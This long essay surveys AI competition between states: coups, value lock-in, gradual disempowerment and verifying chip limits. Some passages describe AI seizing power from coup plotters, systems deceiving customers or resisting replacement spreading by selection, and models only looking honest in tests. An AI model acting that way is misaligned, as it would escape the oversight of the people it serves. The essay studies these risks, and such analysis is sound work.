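Two cases are good evidence that American courts can restrain a government that obeys them. In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, and he returned the mills. A judge also blocked Hegseth's action against Anthropic, at least for a time.

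Courts may be too slow. The June controls lasted 18 days, and Commerce lifted them before any court had decided whether they were legal. Two months is fast for the Supreme Court but could be a long time if AI were improving quickly. The deeper problem is that judges, too, depend on other people to carry out their decisions. When Truman lost, officials handed back the mills because they accepted the ruling, and Truman knew that they would. If AI systems ran the mills and answered only to the president, a ruling would have much less effect.

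Rival companies could help prevent a seizure of power by giving other people comparable AI. If one company's model tried to break into government computers, another company's model might detect it. This works best when several companies have similarly capable models, which is also when they are most tempted to neglect safety. It works badly if the head of the government is the one plotting, since one administration can pressure all the American companies at once. It also doesn't help much if only one company's model runs the army's drones, because an equally capable model in a civilian data centre would have no drones to use against them.

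Open models are harder for a government to control, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Journalists could use them to search leaked documents, and opposition parties could use them to protect their networks. But an open model several months behind the best one may not find the flaws that the best one is exploiting. People also need chips to run large models, and a government can cut the power to a data centre. Open models are more useful for exposing a slow erosion of democracy than for resisting a coup that is under way. The same models can also help criminals and terrorists.

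A developer could train military and government AI models to refuse clearly illegal orders, and let outside experts test them for secret loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors recommend measures of this kind. Governments could also buy from several companies, so that one corrupted model would not control everything, and require several officials to approve any change to what the models will obey. These measures would protect better than a promise by the president, because a plotter would have to defeat them in advance.

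Limits on which orders a model will obey are also hard to get right. A model that refuses too easily could fail in a real emergency, and someone still has to decide which orders are illegal. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who should write such limits. A government that won't accept two limits from a supplier may not accept a model that can disobey the president, even if Congress wrote the rules.

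In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that a human coup would make it much easier for AI systems to seize power. The plotters would have to trust AI with the army and the administration, and they could not easily use people to monitor it, since the plan depends on needing few people. If they misjudged the AI's loyalty, they might take power and then lose it to the AI. That risk ought to discourage careful plotters, but people who attempt coups have often been too confident about who would obey them.

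## Which values end up in the institutions that follow

A few people who seized power with the help of AI could impose their values on everyone else. But an AI race could also change the values people live under without anyone breaking the law. The winner might spread its own values, as the United States did after 1945 when it shaped the rules of world trade and drafted a constitution for Japan. Or the competition might favour certain values whoever wins. If reading citizens' messages helps countries build better AI, privacy could disappear everywhere, even where most people wanted to keep it.

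These dangers call for different policies. Helping the right country makes sense if the wrong one might win. But if competition erodes values, the right country may have given up much of what made it better by the time it wins.

### What the victors built after 1945

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry compares the settlements that followed major wars. He argues that a victorious state can dominate the others, leave them to themselves, or build institutions they are willing to join. The United States mostly chose institutions after 1945. Weaker countries accepted American leadership because the institutions gave them a say and put some limits on American power. The United States accepted those limits because the institutions would keep working in its favour after its lead had shrunk.

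The winner's preferences still shaped the details. Before the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, the British economist John Maynard Keynes proposed a new international currency and more pressure on countries that exported more than they imported. The United States was the largest of these countries and refused, and the final agreement mostly followed the American plan. The International Monetary Fund opened in Washington. Countries received votes roughly in proportion to their contributions, and the United States still has enough votes to block the most important decisions alone.

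In Japan, American officials drafted a new constitution in about a week in February 1946. It renounced war and gave women equal rights with men. Japanese politicians made some changes before they adopted it, and Japan did not amend it over the next 75 years. The Soviet Union set up one-party states in much of the Europe that its army had occupied. Most of these fell within months in 1989, after Moscow had made clear that it would not send troops to save them.

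The contrast supports Ikenberry, since the institutions that people had come to accept outlasted the ones that needed an army. It isn't a clean test, because American aid and trade also helped make Japan and western Europe rich. The United States was much less restrained elsewhere, and helped overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

A country that won an AI race might have less reason to limit its own power. In Ikenberry's account, a victor does so because it needs other countries' co-operation and expects its lead to shrink. A country with a decisive advantage would have neither reason, so it would share power only if it wanted to. The 1945 settlement is therefore a hopeful precedent mainly for a race that leaves the winner with a modest lead.

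### How AI systems carry values

AI can spread values without a treaty or an occupation. Developers train language models to follow rules about what to refuse, which opinions to treat as reasonable and how to describe disputed events. Chinese regulations from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should collect at least 500 questions for a model to refuse, and check that it refuses at least 95% of them.

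American developers write rules too. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, singling out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. A company that wants government contracts therefore has a reason to accept the government's judgment of what counts as neutral.

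Governments also buy complete systems from abroad. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted 63 countries using AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 using technology from American ones. A police force can use the same cameras to find a lost child or to identify protesters, so these sales don't show that China is exporting its form of government. But the seller of a complete system has already made some choices for the buyer, such as how long to keep recordings and who can search them.

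Technical standards can have a similar effect. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were proposing standards for facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose standards many poorer countries adopt. If a standard required cameras to record each person's race, manufacturers everywhere would have a reason to add that feature. A country can gain this influence without building the most powerful AI, as long as other countries want its products.

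### What tests of the models have found

The best-known comparison of Chinese and American models is *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST, the US government's standards institute, published in September 2025. CAISI, NIST's AI centre, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of the Chinese Communist Party's inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American models did.

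That ratio sounds more alarming than the underlying percentages. In one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 model followed misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The political test used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS, so someone asking for help with a spreadsheet would see such answers much less often.

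The evaluation also had a political purpose. CAISI was following an instruction in Trump's AI Action Plan to examine Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the figures wrong, but CAISI counted only Chinese narratives, so the results don't show how often American models repeat misleading claims that suit Washington.

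In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported results in four languages for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because CAISI had expanded its set of questions. The differences between languages suggest that Moonshot was mainly complying with censorship at home, since a company trying to win over foreigners would be unlikely to neglect Spanish and Arabic.

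Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) also compared languages in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, with the context removed, in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 produced more propaganda and more hostility to the United States than OpenAI's model. Most of it was in simplified Chinese, the form used on the mainland, and hardly any was in English.

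The language of a question can change a model's answer even when the subject is not China. The fact-checking site StopFake describes an audit that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers supported the Kremlin's claims. An Estonian report found that DeepSeek's answer to a question about the killings in Bucha included an unrequested statement that China had always supported peace and dialogue.

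A model's country of origin is a less reliable guide to its other values. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that DeepSeek-V3, like other Chinese models, tended to recommend escalation in foreign policy crises. But in an earlier round of the same test, two American models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Meta's Llama, were also among the more aggressive.

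American models have political leanings, which can differ from those of the US government. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave 24 language models 11 tests of political orientation, and most of the models scored left of centre. The US administration that took office the following January was right of centre. An American victory in AI would therefore not settle which Americans' values the models spread.

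Users can also change the values of an open model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But retraining takes some skill and money, and most people will use a model as they find it. The tests provide good evidence that Chinese models carry Chinese censorship on certain subjects, especially when used in Chinese, but much less evidence about whether using these models changes people's minds or whether institutions built around them would become less free.

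### Whether it matters most who wins

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later joined Anthropic, described two ways of thinking about advanced AI in a 2021 essay, *Making the Best of the Most Important Century*. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is who develops it first and what they do with it. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that somebody, perhaps anybody, develops it too hastily. Karnofsky saw some truth in both but expected people to give too much weight to competition, because helping the good side win is exciting and often profitable, and because people tend to be too sure which side is good.

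Korea shows why the competition frame appeals to so many people. In 1945 the Soviet Union occupied the north and the United States the south. The two halves shared a language and a long history, and for a time the north had more industry. Someone born in Pyongyang in 1960 has lived their whole life under a hereditary dictatorship, while someone born in Seoul that year saw military rule end before they turned 30. If AI let one power shape institutions everywhere, which power it was could matter this much to billions of people.

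The case for racing also assumes that a democratic country would remain democratic after winning. Leopold Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitution would ensure this. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that he can't rely on it, because an AI strong enough to overpower other states would also let the few people who controlled it seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman add that because the project would be built quickly and in secret, the public would have no chance to debate who should control it. If nothing could restrain those in control, the best outcome to hope for would be an enlightened despot.

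Democracies have survived desperate wars before. The United States held presidential elections in 1864, during its civil war, and in 1944. British voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, while the war with Japan continued. Both governments suspended important freedoms, and the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, but both gave up most of their emergency powers afterwards. But they had needed millions of soldiers and factory workers to win, and those people expected to vote after the war. A government that won with AI might need less help from its citizens and so owe them much less.

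An invented example shows how much the case for racing depends on this assumption. Suppose a lasting democratic order is worth 100, a lasting dictatorship 20 and losing control of AI 0. Without a race, there is a 5% chance of losing control, and otherwise the democratic country has a 60% chance of winning. Racing raises the chance of losing control to 15% and the chance of winning to 75%. If a victorious democracy has a 95% chance of staying democratic, racing is worth about 65 and not racing about 62. But if racing lowers the chance of staying democratic to 85%, it is worth only about 60, so the democratic country should not race.

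People also disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be compared with the end of humanity. Before the first atomic test, some physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, later said he would rather have accepted Nazi slavery than run that risk. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues quote from Hendrycks and his co-authors, expresses the opposite view. Someone who shares Compton's view will find the caution frame convincing even if the risk of extinction is fairly low.

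### How a regime could make its values last

Bad governments usually end, whether because the dictator dies, the heirs quarrel, officials stop believing in the cause or a neighbour invades. If AI could prevent all of this, a victory by the wrong government would be a far more serious problem. Philosophers call it "value lock-in" when one set of values governs and has become very hard to change.

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) discusses the lock-in of values, partly through the history of China. The Qin dynasty, which unified the country in 221 BC, made strict law and obedience its official philosophy and suppressed other schools of thought, but it collapsed after about 15 years. The Han dynasty later promoted Confucianism, which then shaped Chinese government, with interruptions, until the early twentieth century. MacAskill thinks AI could make values last much longer,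 because software doesn't age and computers can copy it exactly.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out how this might happen. They conclude that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, provided it was powerful enough to defend itself and its AI reliably did what the founders wanted. They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. The table lists the main tasks and some ways the regime could still fail.

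| What the AI would have to do | Why human regimes find it hard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the founders' aims | Successors reinterpret them | The founders may have stated them badly |
| Apply the aims to new situations | Officials disagree about what the founders meant | The aims may give no answer, or a disastrous one |
| Carry out orders indefinitely | Soldiers and officials lose faith | The AI may never have shared the aims |
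| Detect and defeat opposition | Plotters can hide, and informers can lie | Opponents may have strong AI too |
| Survive disasters and attacks | War or famine can bring down a government | A rival state may be just as powerful |

Preserving the founder's aims is the easiest task for a machine. If each new human ruler has a 90% chance of keeping to those aims, they have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten successions. Suppose a regime instead stores its aims in nine computer files, each with a 1% chance of damage in a year, and corrects them every year by comparing the copies. The aims are at risk only if at least five files are damaged in the same year. The chance of that in any given year is about 1 in 80 million.

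That figure depends on the files failing independently. A hacker who reached all nine could change them together, and any mistake in the original would be copied too. Getting a powerful AI to follow the aims in the first place is the harder problem. If the founders failed at that, values that no person had chosen might still become locked in.

Foreign rivals are probably the best protection against lock-in. A regime can't fix the world's values permanently while another state can defeat it or offer its citizens somewhere to flee. To do so, it would need a decisive advantage or an agreement among the great powers to leave one another's systems alone. Even then, the regime's founders could leave room for change, for example by requiring the AI to obey future elections.

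They would have good reason to do so even if their values were admirable. In 1700 most governments accepted slavery, and almost none let women take part in politics. A well-meaning ruler who had locked in the best values of that time would have prevented some of the greatest improvements since. MacAskill suspects that people today are also making moral mistakes they haven't yet noticed. So a country with better values than its rival can still do great harm by making them permanent.

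### When competition chooses the values

A world with several strong powers would be harder for one regime to lock in, but competition between them could still erode things they all value. Allan Dafoe calls this value erosion. In 2020 he extended the argument about neglected safety to anything else that reduces a competitor's performance. His examples include privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies.

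Dafoe recounts in a later handbook chapter that, according to Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, he planned to reply to any suggestion of breaking up Facebook that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Someone could believe that Facebook was too powerful and still decide that doing anything about it would hurt America too much in competition with China. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Dafoe made the general point that once one group has found an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group.

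Competition can also protect a value. Parents pay more for safer car seats, so manufacturers compete to make them safe. A value is in danger when keeping it puts a competitor at a significant disadvantage and nobody can make all the competitors keep it. Governments can often solve this problem within a country by passing a law that binds every company, but no authority can impose such a law on the United States and China.

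An economy that gives up a fixed fraction of its growth to protect its values also falls behind sooner when growth is faster. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one gives up a sixth of its growth to protect something its people care about, such as privacy or free weekends. If it grows at 5% a year and the other at 6%, it will have 34% of their combined output after 70 years. If AI raises the rates to 25% and 30%, the sacrifice is still a sixth, but its share after 70 years is 6%. The faster-growing economy reaches a 90% share after about 56 years at these rates, compared with more than 230 years at the lower ones.

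In this example, even the country with the smaller share grows at 5% a year. Its economy expands about thirtyfold in 70 years, so its people could keep their free weekends and live very comfortably. Their values are in danger only if the larger country uses its size against them, perhaps by building a much bigger army or buying up the chips they need. Fear of this could be enough to make them give up their weekends. Switzerland has long kept its own institutions beside much larger neighbours, partly because those neighbours balanced one another and had agreed to leave it alone.

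### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks applied a similar argument to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants reproduce. AI systems could meet all three conditions. Developers build many models, reuse much of one model in the next, and make more copies of those that earn the most money or win the most battles. If deceiving customers or resisting replacement helped a system succeed, such behaviour could spread without any developer wanting it to.

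Suppose one AI system in a hundred pursues profit more ruthlessly than the rest, and the ratio of ruthless systems to others grows by 10% each time companies replace their systems. Ruthless systems will be in the majority after 49 rounds of replacement. That takes nearly 25 years if companies replace their systems twice a year, which would give regulators time to respond. If AI comes to design its own successors and a round takes a week, the same shift takes less than a year.

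People also breed animals, and centuries of selection have made dogs friendlier to people than wolves are. Developers can similarly retrain a dishonest model or refuse to release it, and customers can reject a system that cheats them. But dishonesty in a model is usually harder to detect than biting in a dog, because the model may have only learned to look honest in tests, and a developer in a race has less time to find out.

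The danger would remain even if AI always obeyed its owners. Rendall and colleagues, citing Hendrycks, note that states which don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. A government with perfectly obedient AI could still tell it to ignore citizens' wishes because a rival government was doing the same. Hendrycks's argument is more convincing about this pressure on owners than about the traits of the machines, because people will keep selecting those traits at least for a while.

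### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without a coup, a foreign conquest or a rebellious AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because these systems can't function without people. People influence them by voting and choosing what to buy, but also, less obviously, because companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to repeat them.

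In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, much of the income that workers now spend would go to the owners of AI instead. Companies would then have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. Governments could come to resemble those funded by oil, which need their citizens' taxes less.

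Kulveit and colleagues say competition between states is one of the main forces behind this process. A country that insisted on human officers, officials and economic planners might fall behind one that handed their work to machines. Each step could make sense to the people taking it. For example, a finance ministry might use AI first to check its forecasts and then to write them, until nobody on its staff could tell whether the forecasts were wrong.

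The process could stop at what they call relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less influence over what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing but who have little power in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

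Protecting people in one area could weaken them in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process, though they suggest measuring human influence and strengthening democratic control over AI.

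The treatment of pensioners is a good reason to doubt that people lose their rights when nobody needs their labour. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet democratic governments spend a great deal on them, because they vote and because most workers have parents and expect to grow old. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters a lot. Countries that have independent courts, honest elections and widely shared ownership of companies before AI takes over much of the work would have a better chance of keeping them.

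However, Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals, police and army, and it has never faced a rival that gained a large advantage by doing without them. Pensioners live among workers who can strike. These cases show that rights can survive when a state doesn't depend on people in one particular way, but no state has yet stopped depending on its people in nearly every way at once.

The argument also depends on continued technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume, openly or not, uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed people to supervise and repair them, workers would keep much of their bargaining power. Even if progress continued, people might still want humans to do some jobs, such as judging a trial or looking after a child. The power this gave workers would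 depend on how many such jobs there were and whether a government could manage without them.

### When rivalry has widened rights

Many people today are freer and better off than their ancestors despite centuries of competition between great powers, which may count against the view that competition erodes values. Dafoe responds that earlier technological revolutions did not all improve people's lives, and that adopting farming may have made many lives worse. He thinks life improved in industrial societies because machines made workers more productive and governments came to need educated people who supported them. AI could reverse this trend if it replaces more labour than it makes useful.

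European history fits that explanation fairly well. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly described how rulers preparing for war raised armies and built tax offices to pay for them. Their subjects often resisted, so many rulers had to offer something in return, such as a say over taxes. But Russia's rulers got their soldiers largely by letting landlords tighten their hold on the serfs. Military competition therefore helped create representative government in some places and strengthen serfdom in others, depending partly on whether people could refuse what the ruler wanted.

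The world wars strengthened the position of people who had no vote. Before 1918, about 40% of British men could not vote, including many who had fought in the trenches. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to women over 30 who met a property test. President Woodrow Wilson told the US Senate that same year that votes for women were vital to winning the war. Campaigners had been demanding the vote for decades, and the war made their demand harder to refuse.

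The Cold War helped the American civil rights movement because the United States was competing with the Soviet Union for the support of newly independent countries in Africa and Asia. Many American restaurants refused to serve those countries' diplomats. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was helping Communist propaganda. Two years later the Court ruled against segregated schools, and the government's radio service, Voice of America, broadcast the news abroad within an hour. The historian Mary Dudziak tells this story in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000).

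The rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the American government a reason to end the most visible racial discrimination, but also an excuse to silence some of the people who protested against it. The State Department took away the passports of the singer Paul Robeson and the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, who had criticised American racism and sympathised with the Soviet Union. The FBI later tapped Martin Luther King's telephones, citing an adviser's alleged links to Communists.

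In these cases, competition helped people when a government needed something that they, or foreigners who were watching, could withhold. An AI race seems likely to weaken citizens' bargaining power, because it mainly requires chips, electricity and a fairly small number of engineers. The engineers could bargain for better safety rules or limits on surveillance while companies still needed them, but most citizens would have less to withhold than the soldiers and factory workers of 1918 did.

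The need for foreign support could last longer. The United States and China both want other countries to use their AI, and a government in Brazil or Indonesia might prefer a system that doesn't spy on its users or lecture them about another country's politics. That preference puts pressure on the two countries only if buyers can inspect the system and switch to another one. The pressure is also much weaker on a secret superintelligence project than on AI that a country wants to sell.

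## How rivals could hold back

A country in an AI race may cut safety tests or give up privacy because it can't count on its rival to keep them. If both sides held back, neither would fall behind by doing so. Governments have tried this with atomic bombs, missile defences and germ weapons, with very mixed results.

### What mutual restraint requires

Under mutual restraint, each rival gives up something it could do, on condition that the others give it up too. A unilateral pause has no such condition, so it lasts only as long as one country or company will accept the disadvantages alone. Deterrence, including MAIM, also restrains rivals, but it does so through threats, and the side making the threat need not give up anything.

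An arms control treaty that only limits numbers may restrain rivals very little. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missile launchers but not their warheads. Both then fitted missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals kept growing. A limit on the number of AI chips could fail in the same way if developers learned to get more out of each chip.

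For restraint to last, the rivals must share an interest in it, as Washington and Beijing presumably do in not losing control of a superintelligence. They must choose a limit that both can recognise, or they will argue about whether anyone has broken it. Each also needs a way to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. Finally, each must be able to respond to cheating before it has lost too much, for example by resuming its own work.

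Whether rivals can respond to cheating in time depends partly on how long the cheater's project takes. If inspectors have a 20% chance each month of finding a secret project, one that takes a year has a 7% chance of finishing undetected. If AI shortened the work to three months, that chance would rise to 51%.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The military and civilian uses of AI look alike, so a government can pass off a weapons project as civilian work. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference would learn many other secrets.

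Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but they make up a small and fairly separate part of the economy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit a power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector who studied a leading AI model's code, training data and uses might find out how a company makes its money and where the army's software is weak. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think an "IAEA for AI" would not work for general-purpose models.

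One proposal, which uses rockets as a precedent, is to make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved missiles into hardened underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel to carry heavier loads. The superpowers made these changes for practical reasons, but the changes also made missiles much easier to recognise.

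Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would set common standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on distinctive chips or separate networks, and show their reasoning in a form people could follow. Auditors would check compliance, and members would share military AI only with countries that adopted the standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group uses similar pressure. Its members withheld sensitive nuclear technology from India until the group granted it an exemption in 2008.

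Companies might join because governments are valuable customers and being shut out of markets can be expensive. American chemical companies took part in the treaty against chemical weapons partly because losing access to regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel's main weakness is that a watermark identifies only the systems a government admits are military. A government that cheated would leave the watermark off, and auditors would again have to search civilian software for hidden weapons programmes. The standards could still help governments that want to avoid frightening each other, especially over drones and missiles that inspectors can examine.

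Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage. They assume the first country to build AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. Anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage would reject that assumption. The cartel would also do little to slow the race, since it would govern how armies use AI rather than how quickly companies improve it.

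### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about detection, since they expect a superintelligence project to be too large to hide.

This conflicts less with the dead zone than it appears to, because Vaynman and Volpe are mostly concerned with AI spread through weapons and businesses, while Katzke and Futerman have one enormous project in mind. Satellites could find that project's data centre, but someone would still have to inspect the work inside.

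Governments may therefore find it easier to limit the largest training runs than to limit what armies do with the finished models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also argues for starting with training, because people don't yet understand AI's dangers well enough to enforce the ideal rule, a ban on only dangerous AI. It therefore uses large training runs as a proxy for dangerous AI.

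That substitute works only while dangerous systems need large training runs. If a better method let a small laboratory build a superintelligence, the project would no longer stand out.

### How inspectors could check chips and data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: tracking new chips, checking what known chips do, and finding hidden ones.

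Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to approved data centres. Governments could close any factory that refused inspection. But China is building its own supply chain, so a treaty would increasingly depend on Beijing letting foreign inspectors into Chinese factories.

At a known data centre, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to check whether the results matched. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would also let inspectors slow the connections between chips. Large training runs depend on fast data exchange between chips much more than answering users' questions does. If inspectors still couldn't rule out forbidden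 training, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be enough, since inspectors can check fairly easily that a building has no electricity.

Finding hidden chips is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could match only 15% of them to specific data centres. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably do better. Smuggled chips would be especially hard to trace. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that smuggling would supply about 7% of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

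Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used about a fifth as many chips, so satellites could have missed it if DeepSeek had wanted to hide it. Companies now use far more chips for their best models, but better methods keep reducing the number needed to train a model of a given ability.

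If a dangerous system would take 100,000 chips to train today, and that number falls by two thirds each year, then in a little over two years a developer could train it at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other checks did. Governments have good reason to start tracking new chips now, before anyone agrees to limit their use, because fewer would go missing in the meantime.

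*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 methods of monitoring and controlling chips by readiness. Ordinary monitoring is mostly available, but the methods a treaty would need most are still being researched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data centre's network traffic for inspectors from both sides. The table covers the main methods.

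| Method | What it could do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | Show how much electricity a data centre is using | Ready |
| Visits by inspectors | Confirm that declared chips are present or switched off | Ready, if governments allow entry |
| Trusted traffic recorder | Preserve evidence of the data entering and leaving a group of chips | Outline design |
| Meters inside chips | Record how much computing each chip has done | In research |
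| Proof of training | Confirm how a developer trained a model without revealing its secrets | In research |
| Off switches inside chips | Stop chips that someone uses in breach of the agreement | In research |

Even perfect meters would measure the amount of computing rather than how dangerous the resulting model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. No comparable instrument can show what an AI model will do, because researchers don't yet understand models well enough to settle disputes about them.

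### The Baruch Plan and who goes first

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy. An authority would control uranium mines and the most dangerous plants, and inspect other nuclear work. No country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

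The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before discussing controls. In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council never adopted it.

The American and Soviet plans for nuclear disarmament would each have made one side take the greater risk. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have admitted inspectors and stopped their own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before they could check whether the Soviets were building any. Even a better compromise might have failed, because Stalin badly wanted a bomb.

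If the United States and China both froze AI development today, the United States would keep its lead in models and chips, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that this was the purpose. Washington might have to offer China something in return, such as access to medical discoveries or permission to catch up to an agreed level. Many American politicians would find either hard to accept.

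### Why the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 lasted 30 years. It allowed each superpower two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Two years later, they cut the limit to one site each. The treaty also banned whole kinds of defence, including systems based at sea or in space. Both sides wanted to avoid an expensive race in which each new defence led the other to build more missiles.

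Each side could also detect most violations early. A national missile defence needed enormous radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph. The treaty banned both sides from interfering with these satellites, and a joint commission discussed suspicious activity.

In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty and later dismantled the radar. The United States could safely spend years complaining because a single radar gave the Soviet Union no quick way to win a war.

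Like these radars, large AI data centres take time to build and are hard to hide. But analysts could learn a lot about a radar from its location and the direction it faced, while they can tell little about the work inside a data centre from the outside. A country that broke an AI agreement might also gain an advantage within months.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because the United States no longer wanted it. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States withdrew the following June. Even good verification of a rival's compliance can't keep a government in a treaty it wants to leave.

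### How the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, also of 1972, bans countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research.

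In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed an institute of Biopreparat, which was part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

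Biological weapons share some of the dead zone's problems. A factory can use the same equipment to grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

This history suggests that big projects are not always easy to detect. Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for well over a decade despite its size, although western intelligence agencies had suspicions. An AI project would use much more electricity, but it might need far less time. Pasechnik's defection also shows how valuable a single insider can be, so protecting whistleblowers could be one of the cheapest parts of an AI agreement.

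The convention was still worth having. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, partly because it didn't think it needed them. Countries that had reached the same conclusion lost little by joining, and no government now openly claims to have such weapons. But this kind of trust is safer when a country that cheats can't gain permanent control over everyone else.

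### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

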